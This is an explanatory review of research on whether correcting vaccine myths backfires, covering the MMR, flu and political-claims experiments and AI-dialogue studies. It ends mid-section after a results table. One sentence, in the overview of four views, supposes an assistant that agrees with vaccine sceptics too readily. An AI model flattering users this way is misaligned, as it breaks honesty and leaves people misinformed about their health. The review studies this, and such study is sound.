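# Whether AI assistants' corrections of vaccine misinformation backfire

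## What a backfire effect is and how an AI correction differs from a leaflet

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the false belief it addresses. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for the effect since the mid-2000s, often using vaccines as the test case. The same question now applies to corrections from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Suppose a parent tells an assistant that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. The assistant replies that it does not, and explains that researchers have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates. It adds that the first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get the vaccine, so the vaccine can look like the cause.

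After the correction, the parent may believe the claim less, or exactly as much as before. The belief may also weaken and then gradually return over the following weeks, which psychologists call belief regression. Or the parent may become more certain than before that the vaccine causes autism, and only this outcome is backfire. A correction that does nothing wastes a few minutes, and one whose effect fades still helps for a while. Neither is a reason for an assistant to leave a false claim uncorrected, but a real backfire would be.

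*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) points out that many studies claiming to have found backfire in fact found only fading. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) gives an example of fading from polling on Barack Obama's birthplace. More Americans accepted that Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the figure had slipped back to its earlier level. Backfire also differs from the continued influence effect, in which people go on using a false claim in their reasoning after a credible correction. The parent in the example might accept that the studies found no link and still ask to put the injection off for a year, which is disappointing but isn't backfire, because the parent has moved in the right direction.

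### Two comparisons

To tell whether a belief has grown stronger after a correction, researchers compare it with either the answers of a control group that received no correction or the person's own answer beforehand. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) counts a rise against either baseline as a backfire effect. The two baselines can give different results because people's answers vary even when nobody corrects them.

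In the 2023 experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the control group read two sheets of general advice on medical errors and safer healthcare, with nothing about vaccine safety. Immediately afterwards, 20% of that group gave more misinformed answers about vaccines than they had at the start. Comparing these people only with their own earlier answers would count this as a backfire effect, even though they had read no correction. Among people who had read vaccine myths paired with facts, the share was 5%.

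Whole groups drift too. In two experiments with 388 and 532 participants, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found that belief in a set of false claims rose slightly over three weeks among people who had received no correction and had merely rated the claims twice. The remedy is to measure both groups twice and subtract one change from the other:

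Effect = (after − before, corrected group) − (after − before, control group)

Take some invented numbers, on a scale where 100 means complete certainty that MMR causes autism. The corrected group starts at 40 and ends at 44. The control group starts at 40 and ends at 47. The effect is (44 − 40) − (47 − 40), or 4 − 7, which is −3. The corrected people believe the claim more than they did before, and anyone looking at them alone would report a backfire. Yet they believe it less than they would have without the correction, so the correction worked, if only a little. A positive result would have meant backfire. (Where the scale measures willingness to vaccinate, the signs swap over and a negative result is the bad one.)

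Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer recommend this design partly because it does not depend entirely on the two groups starting out alike. The control group also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by milder ones. As of 2020, they knew of only one backfire study that had used the design.

### Why a correction might backfire

The best-known explanation is worldview backfire, which goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), whose experiments on political beliefs brought the effect to wide attention. In this account, a correction threatens a belief that the person wants to defend, so the person looks for counter-arguments, finds several, and ends up with more reasons for the belief than before. If this is right, corrections should backfire among people who hold the belief strongly or who treat the issue as part of who they are.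 They should not backfire among casual doubters, or on a subject that hardly anybody's identity depends on, such as whether the yeast spread Marmite contains meat. The account is vaguer about timing, although Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues waited three weeks before asking their participants again, reasoning that a motive to defend a belief should have more effect after a long delay.

Familiarity backfire can occur even when people have no motive to reject a correction. Denying that vaccines cause autism means repeating the claim, and people tend to take familiar statements for true ones. Psychologists call this tendency the illusory truth effect, and it is well established for claims that people meet repeatedly without any correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, distinguish the sense of having met something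 before, which is automatic and lasts, from the memory of where one met it and what else came with it, which fades. Some weeks after a correction, people may therefore still find the myth familiar but forget that it was denied.

This account therefore predicts that backfire will affect quite different people. It should be most likely when a standalone correction reaches someone who has never heard the myth, because a first encounter adds the most familiarity. It should also grow with time after the correction, affect older people more because their recollection is weaker, and follow a bare "false" more readily than a full explanation. The MMR claim is a poor candidate for backfire because many people already know it. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, reported in June 2026 that 66% of US adults had heard the false claim that MMR vaccines are a proven cause of autism.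 Only 36% had heard the myth that mRNA vaccines can alter DNA, so a correction would be the first encounter for many people. A parent who brings a claim to an assistant has already heard it, but an assistant that also rebutted five other myths might introduce a few.

A third mechanism, fear-driven backfire, comes from frightening material that can accompany the facts. Health campaigns have shown photographs of children with measles, or told the story of a baby who nearly died of it. Such material raises anxiety, and a parent deciding about an injection may attach that anxiety to the injection instead of the disease. This backfire should follow frightening pictures and stories, presumably while the alarm is fresh, but not a dry account of the evidence. Ecker and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that fear appeals do work when people feel able to avert the threat, as smokers can by quitting.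 Vaccination ought to qualify, since one appointment deals with the danger. The parents most likely to react badly would then be those who already doubt that the vaccine is a safe way to avoid the disease.

### Belief, attitude, intention and uptake

A parent can stop believing that vaccines cause autism and still refuse the vaccine, so it matters whether an experiment measured belief, attitude, intention or uptake. Belief is whether someone accepts a particular claim, such as "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children". Attitude is a general leaning for or against vaccines, which questionnaires measure with statements like "I feel safe after being vaccinated". Intention is what people say they will do about a vaccine, and uptake is whether the child gets it.

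A correction can change beliefs about vaccines without making people more willing to vaccinate. In a 2023 experiment by Ecker and colleagues with 380 adults in the United Kingdom, those who read myths paired with facts believed less in the autism link and worried less about side effects than the control group, but their hesitancy about vaccinating did not differ. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, studied 1,759 American parents and found that a correction lowered belief that vaccines cause autism, but also lowered the intention to vaccinate a future child among the parents least favourable to vaccines. They suspected that these parents had called other worries to mind to defend their position. Whether such a correction counts as a success or a backfire therefore depends on whether a study measures belief about autism or intention to vaccinate.

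Uptake is the outcome that matters for measles, and the hardest to measure. Because of cost and privacy, Nyhan and colleagues could only ask parents to rate, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to vaccinate a future child. Some newer trials come closer to measuring uptake. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial among 2,671 parents in China that counted the daughters who had received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) or had an appointment for it. An appointment doesn't guarantee vaccination, but it is stronger evidence than a stated intention.

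### From the leaflet to the conversation

Nearly all the evidence for backfire comes from fixed texts. Nyhan and colleagues tested an autism correction taken almost word for word from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The myths-and-facts material in the 2023 experiment by Ecker and colleagues listed ten myths, one per page, each with the matching fact underneath. Everyone in a group read the same text, which they had not asked for and could not reply to.

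Users usually start the exchange with an AI assistant. KFF found in June 2026 that 29% of US adults turn to AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. This removes an old obstacle to correction, since people who see a false claim seldom see its rebuttal. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A parent who types the MMR claim into an assistant may get the rebuttal seconds later. But the parent also chooses the assistant, words the question and decides when to stop reading, which leaves room for selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with what one already believes. In leaflet experiments, researchers prevent this by giving the correction to everyone in the group.

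The reply can also address the user's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, argue that "canned" rebuttals fail because two people may believe the same theory on quite different evidence. They asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and say what persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those particular reasons in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. Similarly, a parent who worries about vaccines because a nephew stopped talking soon after an injection would get an answer about timing and coincidence rather than one about preservatives.

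Finally, the user can argue back, which looks like the biggest difference from a leaflet but seems to matter less than one would think. On the worldview account it might even be dangerous, because it lets a committed sceptic rehearse every objection. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by changing one feature of the AI conversation at a time. The fall in belief stayed largely intact when they replaced the dialogue with a single message written for the individual, or told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. It shrank substantially when they told the model to persuade without evidence or argument. The gain over a leaflet may therefore come mostly from supplying facts that fit the reader's reasons, and Costello and colleagues suspect that a human who could supply comparable evidence might do about as well. However, their participants discussed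 many kinds of conspiracy theories, in conversations that the researchers had arranged and paid for, so the results may not apply to a vaccine sceptic who opens an assistant at home, perhaps hoping for agreement.

There are roughly four views about correcting such a sceptic. The first is that correcting vaccine myths can backfire, especially among the people most opposed to vaccines, and that the risk is the same whether the correction comes from an assistant or a leaflet. The second, which Nyhan now shares, is that backfire is rare and corrections usually reduce false belief, though the gain often fades. The third and more hopeful view is that talking to an AI makes sceptical people less sceptical. It is based on recent trials such as *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, which compared ChatGPT with a fact sheet. The fourth is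 that the greater risk comes from the answers sceptics look for and get, including those from an assistant that agrees with them too readily, so they may never see a correction.

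## The case that correcting vaccine myths can backfire

People who think correcting vaccine myths can backfire argue that a correction can leave the most doubtful people more doubtful, or less willing to vaccinate, and that a health agency looking only at the average reader would not notice. Hardly any of them think every correction backfires. Their case rests mainly on five papers published between 2010 and 2019 and one experiment that was never published in a journal.

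### Conservatives and the Iraqi weapons

The earliest of the five papers was not about vaccines. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about a campaign speech in which George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A reader could take this to mean that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. For about half the students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, the official American investigation that had found no stockpiles or active weapons programme. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them.

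On average the correction did nothing. Kristin Sainani and Regina Nuzzo, who teach statistics and went back to the original data for their podcast *Normal Curves*, report a mean of 2.4 with the correction and 2.4 without it. But Nyhan and Reifler expected conservatives to resist more than liberals, so they used a model that lets the effect of the correction vary with a student's politics:

Belief = b0 + b1 × correction + b2 × ideology + b3 × correction × ideology + b4 × political knowledge

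Here "correction" is 1 for students who read it and 0 for the rest, and ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). The effect of the correction on a student is therefore b1 + b3 × ideology. If b3 is positive, the correction can lower belief among liberals and raise it among conservatives without changing the average. Nyhan and Reifler found a positive b3 that would rarely arise by chance. Among the 33 students to the right of centre, 32% of those who didn't see the correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw it. Among the other 97, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

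Distrust of the press doesn't explain the result very well. Both groups read the same words from Bush, and a conservative who distrusted the news agency could have ignored the extra paragraph and kept the same belief. In a second round of experiments with 197 students in spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the label made no detectable difference. They preferred the worldview account, although they had not measured whether conservatives argued with the correction in their heads.

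The 2006 results were mixed. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue seemed to backfire among conservatives, 36% of whom agreed with the claim without the correction and 67% with it. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, meant to test liberals, neither reduced nor increased their belief in it. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the result reversed, and conservatives who read the correction believed less strongly that Iraq had had the weapons. The war may have mattered less to conservatives by then, or they may have followed the Bush administration in justifying it on other grounds. Nyhan and Reifler also separately analysed the 34 students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were right of centre. The correction had no clear effect in either direction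 on the conservatives in this group, and Nyhan and Reifler conceded that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

The 2005 result also rests on fewer students than its percentages suggest. When Sainani and Nuzzo sorted the students by the seven points of the ideology scale, most of the backfire came from those who called themselves simply "conservative". Their average belief was 2.8 without the correction and 4.2 with it, but each average came from only five students. Centrists and the "somewhat conservative" showed a smaller difference in the same direction, of about half a point. Only four students were "very conservative", and all four were in the control group, so none had read the correction. The model nevertheless predicts that the correction would raise belief among such students by more than a point.

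The 2010 paper is weak evidence that corrections backfire in general. Its lasting contribution was the method of measuring people's attitudes and then checking whether a correction that looks harmless on average harms those who like it least.

### Less belief in the myth and less willingness to vaccinate

Nyhan and colleagues used that method with American parents in the summer of 2011, and their experiment is still the best evidence for a backfire over vaccines. They asked parents eight questions about their attitudes to vaccines, and about twelve days later assigned the 1,759 who came back to five groups of between 337 and 374. One group read an explanation of why scientists do not think MMR causes autism. Another read a plain description of the symptoms and dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, and a third read a mother's account of her baby son's stay in hospital with measles. A fourth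 saw photographs of children with the three diseases, and the control group read about the costs and benefits of feeding birds. The written messages about vaccines and disease did not name the CDC as their source, so parents who distrusted the agency could not have been reacting to its name.

Nyhan and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If 70% of a group say they are very likely to vaccinate, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The table compares each message with the text on bird feeding, and a ratio below 1 means people who saw the message were less likely to give a high answer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

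| Message | Agrees that some vaccines cause autism | Expects serious side effects from MMR | Would give MMR to a future child | Would give MMR to a future child (least favourable third of parents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism correction | 0.55* | 0.81 | 0.52* | 0.36* |
| Description of the diseases | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Measles story | 1.35 | 1.92* | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Photographs of sick children | 1.47* | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

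The autism text worked as a correction of a false belief. Nyhan and colleagues had predicted that it would make the third of parents least favourable to vaccines believe the myth more firmly, but it did not. Among these parents, the estimated share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism was 8.9% in the control group and 5.1% in the group that read the correction. Sceptical parents showed no sign of resisting the correction more than other parents did.

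But intentions to vaccinate were lower after the correction among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes. Their predicted chance of being "very likely" to give MMR to a future child was 70% in the control group and 45% after the correction. The odds were therefore 2.33 and 0.82, which roughly matches the odds ratio of 0.36 in the table. Among parents with more favourable attitudes, the estimates suggested a rise, but nearly all of those parents meant to vaccinate anyway, so their intentions had little room to increase.

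The least favourable third averaged 3.0 out of 5 on the attitude scale, the midpoint, and most of those who read about bird feeding said they were very likely to vaccinate, so they weren't committed opponents of vaccination. If the result is right, a page of accurate information put off the waverers whom health agencies most want to persuade. Some of the 25-point drop may come from parents who moved only from "very likely" to "somewhat likely", which is a smaller loss than refusal.

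Nyhan and colleagues suspected that the correction might bring other worries to mind, which could explain why somebody would accept it and then want the vaccine less. Suppose a mother feels uneasy about MMR and would give autism as her reason. When she reads that scientists have looked for the link and not found it, she loses her explanation but still feels uneasy. She looks for another, such as the number of injections or the manufacturer's motives, and those worries are fresh in her mind when she answers the question about a future child.

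This account is plausible and would explain why belief and intention diverged, but Nyhan and colleagues did not ask parents what had come to mind. The only other worry they measured was fear of serious side effects. If the correction had led parents to look for further objections, that fear might have been expected to increase, but it did not. The odds ratio of 0.81 points slightly towards less fear, and there was no evidence that sceptical parents differed from the rest. But any new objections may have had nothing to do with side effects.

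The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Nyhan and colleagues estimate that the correction's effect on intention differed between the most and least favourable parents by a factor of 8.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 57.49. The low end would be a modest difference and the high end an implausibly large one. The least favourable third contained 678 parents split among five messages, so the crucial comparison is between two groups of roughly 135, and results that appear in only part of a sample are generally less reliable.

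The photographs and the measles story did a different kind of harm. Parents who saw the photographs were more likely to agree that vaccines cause autism, although the pictures had nothing to do with autism. Among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, the predicted share who strongly agreed was 12.6%, against 8.9% in the control group. The story raised the share who thought serious side effects from MMR were "very likely" from 7.7% to 13.8%. Nyhan and colleagues call this danger priming, and it is what we would expect if fear drives backfire. The plain description of the same diseases had no such effect, which fits the idea that the alarm matters more than the information. However, the effect of the photographs on autism belief was not clearly different from that of the story or the description.

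The photographs and the story didn't make parents less willing to vaccinate, and they weren't corrections, because they didn't address a false claim. The findings are a reason not to frighten parents, but they don't bear on whether anyone should tell a parent that the autism claim is false.

### The same pattern with the flu vaccine

Belief in a myth and intention to vaccinate also fell together in a study of the flu vaccine. In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) surveyed 1,000 American adults in October 2012 and found that 43% thought the flu vaccine could give them flu. One group read a correction adapted from the CDC's website, another read about the dangers of flu, and a control group read nothing. Before this, everyone rated how much they worried about serious side effects from vaccines in general, and Nyhan and Reifler treated the 24% who were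 "very" or "extremely" concerned as a separate group.

The correction reduced belief in the myth among both worried and unworried people. In the worried group, it lowered the predicted share who accepted the myth from 70% to 51%, but it also lowered the predicted share who said they were likely to get a flu vaccine from 46% to 27%. Among everyone else, the correction did not reliably change intention to vaccinate, and the warning about flu made no difference to either group. Nyhan and Reifler again suggest that the worried people had brought other concerns to mind.

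A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the correction. The leaflet explained that the injected vaccine contains only killed viruses, and that in trials comparing it with injections of salt water, vaccinated people had sorer, redder arms but no more fever or coughing. It also explained that the nasal spray contains live but weakened viruses, and that some people who have had the spray report a runny nose, chills, tiredness, a sore throat and headaches. A reader already nervous about side effects could accept that none of this is flu and still like the vaccine less after reading the list. In that case, the other concerns came from the leaflet itself, and a better-written correction might avoid the problem. Nyhan and Reifler did not test other wordings, and they acknowledge that other messages could have different effects.

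The statistical evidence is weak here too. The worried group had 226 people across the three conditions, and the fall in intention barely reached significance. When Nyhan and Reifler asked the same questions again in November, they found no significant effect on intention. But 24% of the "extremely concerned" had dropped out, compared with 8% of those with no concern at all, and the researchers consider the second round inconclusive. Haglin (2017) later repeated the experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* and did not find the backfire.

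Still, this was the second vaccine for which the most anxious people had accepted a correction and then become less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler also cite an earlier example, a 1996 study of the whooping cough vaccine by Jacqueline Meszaros and colleagues. After reading accurate information about the vaccine, parents who did not vaccinate saw it as less dangerous but felt less inclined to use it.

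All three results raise the question of whether believing a vaccine myth is what makes people avoid the vaccine. If it is, people who stop believing the myth should become more willing to be vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler raise the possibility that the myth is only one expression of a general dislike of vaccines, in which case correcting myths one at a time is unlikely to achieve much. But even then, a correction should leave people's intention to vaccinate roughly unchanged. A fall in intention requires some further cause, such as the search for new objections or a list of symptoms in the text.

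### Whether repeating a myth spreads it

For years the leading evidence for familiarity backfire was an experiment whose write-up almost nobody had read. Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz ran it with a CDC flyer on flu vaccination, and Schwarz, Sanna, Skurnik and colleagues (2007) described it in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*. The flyer listed myths, such as "The side effects are worse than the flu", and answered them with facts. Some participants read it, some read a version with only the facts, and some read no flyer. They answered questions either immediately or half an hour later.

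Immediately after reading the mixed flyer, people took 4% of the myths for facts and 3% of the facts for myths. Half an hour later, they took 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. If they had forgotten the flyer and were guessing, both mistakes should have become more common, whereas people who judged statements by whether they seemed familiar would call nearly everything true. Schwarz and colleagues also reported that after half an hour, readers of the mixed flyer had less favourable attitudes to flu vaccination and lower intentions to get vaccinated than people who had read nothing, while the facts-only flyer still had a positive effect.

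The memory results cannot establish a backfire on their own. Mistaking 15% of myths for facts is worse than mistaking 4%, but people who had never seen the flyer might have accepted well over 15%. A well-known experiment published by the same group in 2005 has the same limitation. Older adults heard claims such as "Shark cartilage is good for your arthritis", each labeled true or false. Three days later, they took 40% of the false claims for true if they had been warned three times, and fewer than 30% if they had been warned once. This challenges the idea that repeating a warning makes it safer, but showing a backfire would require comparing warned people with people who had never heard the claim.

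The case for a backfire from the flu flyer depends entirely on a comparison with people who read no flyer, and no journal ever published that comparison. Sainani and Nuzzo found what looks like a finished draft in the Internet Archive, under the title "Myths and Facts About the Flu: Health Education Campaigns Can Reduce Vaccination Intentions". In that draft, people who had read the mixed flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated the following winter at 3.2 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had read nothing. Flyer readers rated the vaccine's importance at 3 and the others rated it at 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The draft therefore shows neither of the harms that the 2007 review reported.

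Sainani and Nuzzo acknowledge that this may not be the final version, but they think it would be odd for the results to change so much between drafts. The draft's title is puzzling if intentions were the same in both groups. Perhaps the mixed flyer did worse than the facts-only flyer. That would be a reason to prefer plain facts, but it would not mean the mixed flyer left people worse off than no flyer.

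In a 2007 review, Schwarz and colleagues concluded that in most cases it was safer to stick to the facts and not repeat a myth at all. *The Debunking Handbook*, a 2011 guide for journalists and science communicators, warned that backfire effects were a real risk. Nearly a decade after the review, Schwarz, Newman and Leach still cautioned policymakers in *Making the Truth Stick & the Myths Fade* that articles pairing myths with facts might spread the myths. The experiments on MMR and flu gave another reason for caution. In *The "Backfire Effect"*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Oxenham (2015) suggested that health agencies might do better to say nothing than to use the CDC's existing text, although he wanted to see the findings replicated first.

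Two later experiments seemed to provide the published evidence of backfire that the flyer study lacked. In *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017), 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples completed the experiment. One group read a booklet pairing ten vaccine myths with facts, taken from the World Health Organization's website. A second group saw tables comparing the risks of the diseases with the risks of MMR, a third saw photographs of unvaccinated children with those diseases, and a control group read about avoiding medical errors. Ecker and colleagues borrowed this design for their 2023 experiment, which did not reproduce the backfire.

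Immediately after reading, the myths-and-facts group believed in the autism link no more than the control group did. A week later, its average belief was 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, and its hesitancy about vaccinating a child was almost a full point higher on a six-point scale. The photographs did even worse on expectations of serious side effects. People who had seen them expected such effects more than the control group did, by about 0.7 points at first and 2.2 points after a week, so if fear was responsible, it grew over that time.

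These are large effects for a booklet, and they depend heavily on the control group, students who had read about medical errors. In the myths-and-facts group, belief in the autism link rose by 1.13 points between the reading and the following week. But that rise could just be the booklet's initial effect fading, so the evidence for a backfire has to come from the comparison with the control group. Sainani and Nuzzo examined the data and found that the control group had been younger and much less hesitant about vaccines than the other groups before anyone read anything. A difference in hesitancy that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

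The groups were also suspiciously even in other ways. Fourteen of the original 134 students had dropped out, yet exactly 30 remained in each of the four groups, with 18 women in three of them and 19 in the other. Sainani and Nuzzo could not find out why, and concluded that the students had not been properly randomised. If the control group was less sceptical from the start, its lower scores a week later provide little evidence about the booklet's effect.

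In the follow-up, Pluviano, Watt and colleagues (2019), in *Parents' beliefs in misinformation about vaccines are strengthened by pro-vaccine campaigns*, moved from students to 60 Italian parents, half of whom read the myths-and-facts booklet. The published averages allow the subtraction described earlier, except that the "before" score comes from just after the reading. On the five-point autism question, the booklet group went from 2.27 to 2.63 over the week and the control group from 2.37 to 2.17:

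(2.63 − 2.27) − (2.17 − 2.37) = 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56

The positive result means the booklet group moved towards the myth relative to the others. But more than a third of the difference comes from the control group, which grew less inclined to blame vaccines for autism during a week in which the experimenters had told them only about medical errors. Familiarity with the myth can't explain that change. Parents in the control group were also six years older on average (38 against 32), a gap that randomly assigning 60 people would very rarely produce. The booklet did not change how willing parents were to vaccinate.

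### A loss of intention without a gain in belief

The results for parents are close to opposites, although supporters of the backfire view often cite all these experiments together as though they had found one effect. In the 2019 experiment, the Italian parents came to believe the myth more but were just as willing to vaccinate. In the 2014 paper, the sceptical American parents believed the myth less but became less willing to vaccinate. No single mechanism predicts both results. If repeating the myth had made the American parents less willing, their belief in the autism link should have gone up.

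The case for backfire is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. The 2014 result concerns intention to vaccinate, so evidence that corrections reduce false belief does not refute it. Nyhan and colleagues also found that false belief fell, and they point out that they would have missed the harm if they had measured only belief. Testing their result would require correcting the autism claim for parents who already have doubts about vaccines, then measuring whether they still intend to vaccinate or, better, whether they do. Likewise, if an AI assistant convinces a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, the transcript does not show whether that parent will vaccinate their child.

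## The case that backfire is rare and corrections usually lower false belief

Most researchers who study corrections now think backfires are rare. A typical correction lowers belief in the false claim, though often only slightly and briefly. The evidence comes partly from repeats of the vaccine experiments, in which the backfires mostly did not reappear, and partly from much larger studies of political claims. Nyhan and Reifler themselves contributed to some of the later work against the backfire effect.

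### Repeating the vaccine experiments

Ecker and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a 2013 experiment in which Cameron and colleagues tested the CDC flu flyer from Skurnik's unpublished study. They measured what people knew about the flu vaccine, gave some of them the flyer, which mixed myths with facts, and gave others material that left the myths out. They questioned everyone again a week later. Misconceptions fell in every group, most among people who had read the myths beside the facts and least among those who had read only the facts. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Schwarz's advice to avoid repeating myths.

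Haglin repeated the flu-vaccine correction in 2017 as part of a larger survey about flu vaccines, and the backfire did not recur. *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, a summary of the study, reports as the main outcome that false belief did not increase. However, false belief had not increased in the original study either. The harm in that study was a fall in willingness to have the vaccine, which a result about belief does not address.

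The 2023 experiment by Ecker and colleagues is more informative. They reused Pluviano and colleagues' booklet, risk charts and photographs, recruited British adults online in May and June 2021, and divided them into five groups of 70 to 81. Three groups saw the original materials and one was the control group. The fifth read the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without corrective facts, which should backfire most if the familiarity account is right.

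Ecker and colleagues also used seven questions to measure each outcome (concern about side effects, belief in the autism link and hesitancy about vaccinating), while the original experiment had used one. All participants answered straight after reading and again a week later. They also answered three of the questions before reading, which gave a second baseline.

No message raised any of the three outcomes above the control group's level at either time. The myths paired with facts immediately lowered concern about side effects and belief in the autism link. A week later the advantage over the control group was smaller and no longer passed the stricter threshold that Ecker and colleagues had set to account for multiple comparisons. The bare myths, the charts and the photographs made no reliable difference. The researchers also found no backfire when they looked separately at parents, or when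 they used only the three questions from the original study.

Oddly, the control group also gave less misinformed answers after reading its two sheets on healthcare, perhaps because people who have just answered a page of questions about vaccines can guess what the researchers hope to hear. This improvement made it harder for any message to look helpful by comparison and easier for one to look harmful. No message looked harmful even so, which makes the absence of backfire more convincing.

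The evidence about committed sceptics is thinner. Ecker and colleagues scored people on their attitude to vaccines and how central that attitude was to their identity, then examined the most concerned third. The booklet reduced this group's worry about side effects at first, and no message made the group more misinformed or more hesitant. More extreme groups, such as the most concerned tenth, showed no backfire either. But few people in the sample had strong doubts about childhood vaccines, so many in the top third may have been only mildly concerned. That third also had only about 127 people, roughly 25 per message.

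None of these experiments repeated the 2014 study, which found that correcting the claim that MMR causes autism made doubtful American parents less willing to give MMR to a future child. The 2023 experiment comes closest, because it measured willingness to vaccinate among the most concerned, and it found no reliable difference between the booklet and the control group. However, the 2014 odds ratio of 0.36 corresponds to a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. With only 25 people in each group of the 2023 experiment, a gap of that size would reach statistical significance about half the time. The 2023 result is therefore some evidence against the 2014 finding, but not enough to overturn it. A proper test would need the original correction and a few hundred parents who have doubts.

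In the 2023 experiment, no message made people more willing to vaccinate, even among those who were hesitant at the start. Any true effect was probably small, and Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect such an effect reliably. They suggest that changing what people do may take more than a single short message.

### Claims that divide people by party

If corrections backfire because they threaten a person's worldview, political claims should produce the effect most readily. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting political claims on 52 issues, including polarised ones. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

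Testing many issues matters as much as testing many people. After the Iraq result reversed in 2006, a defender of backfire could say that conservatives no longer cared enough about the war. It is much harder to say that about 52 issues at once. If the corrections had done nothing, chance alone would have produced about one apparently significant backfire, so finding none is a strong result.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Processing political misinformation*, a study of Donald Trump's statements and the people who believed them, describes two experiments in which belief in false claims stayed below its starting level after an explanation. Guess and Coppock (2018) studied opinions instead, using three large survey experiments to test whether evidence against someone's opinion hardens it, which they call backlash. Nyhan cites their work as evidence that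 people on opposite sides of an issue tend to shift in parallel when they read the same information. The gap between the two sides can remain if both move the same distance.

Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to test a correction of a claim Trump had made about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs among people who read it, whichever candidate they supported. By 2021 Nyhan was calling backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". He complained that journalists had made far too much of the 2010 paper, in which only two of the five experiments had shown a backfire. ABC News, for example, had told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

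Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reached a similar view in their 2020 review. They suspected that many reported backfires came from unreliable questions, and worried that participants might answer as they thought the researchers expected. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study of environmental messages, cites their warning that "virtually all participants" in one memory experiment had correctly guessed its purpose. This worry also applies to results suggesting that corrections work, because participants who guess that the researchers want to see minds change can easily give the answers they want.

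The political studies mostly measured what people believed, so they also provide little evidence about parents who accept a correction and then decline the vaccine. Nyhan notes that people often accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their side, for instance by changing whom they blame, or say they distrust the information they just learned. Sometimes their opinions on the issue don't change. This looks like a milder version of the 2014 result. In this literature, it is much more common for opinions to stay the same than to move in the wrong direction.

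### Telling people about a myth they had never heard

Familiarity backfire had one refuge left after these failures: the standalone correction of an obscure claim.

In 2020 Ecker and colleagues designed three experiments to make this kind of backfire as likely as possible. They chose 12 claims that hardly anyone knew. Half were true, such as the claim that the unicorn is Scotland's national animal. Some participants saw each claim in a mock social-media post, marked "TRUE" or "FALSE" with a tick or a cross, but with no explanation to help them remember the verdict. A week later, these participants rated statements that would make sense only if the claims were true, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had never seen the claims. In the third experiment, participants also had to memorise a pattern of dots while they read, and the harder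 pattern left them less attention for the verdict.

The table gives the average scores for the false claims. Each figure comes from 92 to 150 people. A positive difference means the correction made people reason more as though the claim were true.

| Experiment | Never saw the claim | Saw only the correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.06 | 5.40 | +0.34 |
| Second | 5.01 | 4.99 | −0.02 |
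| Third, easy dot pattern | 5.11 | 4.74 | −0.37 |
| Third, hard dot pattern | 5.11 | 5.08 | −0.03 |

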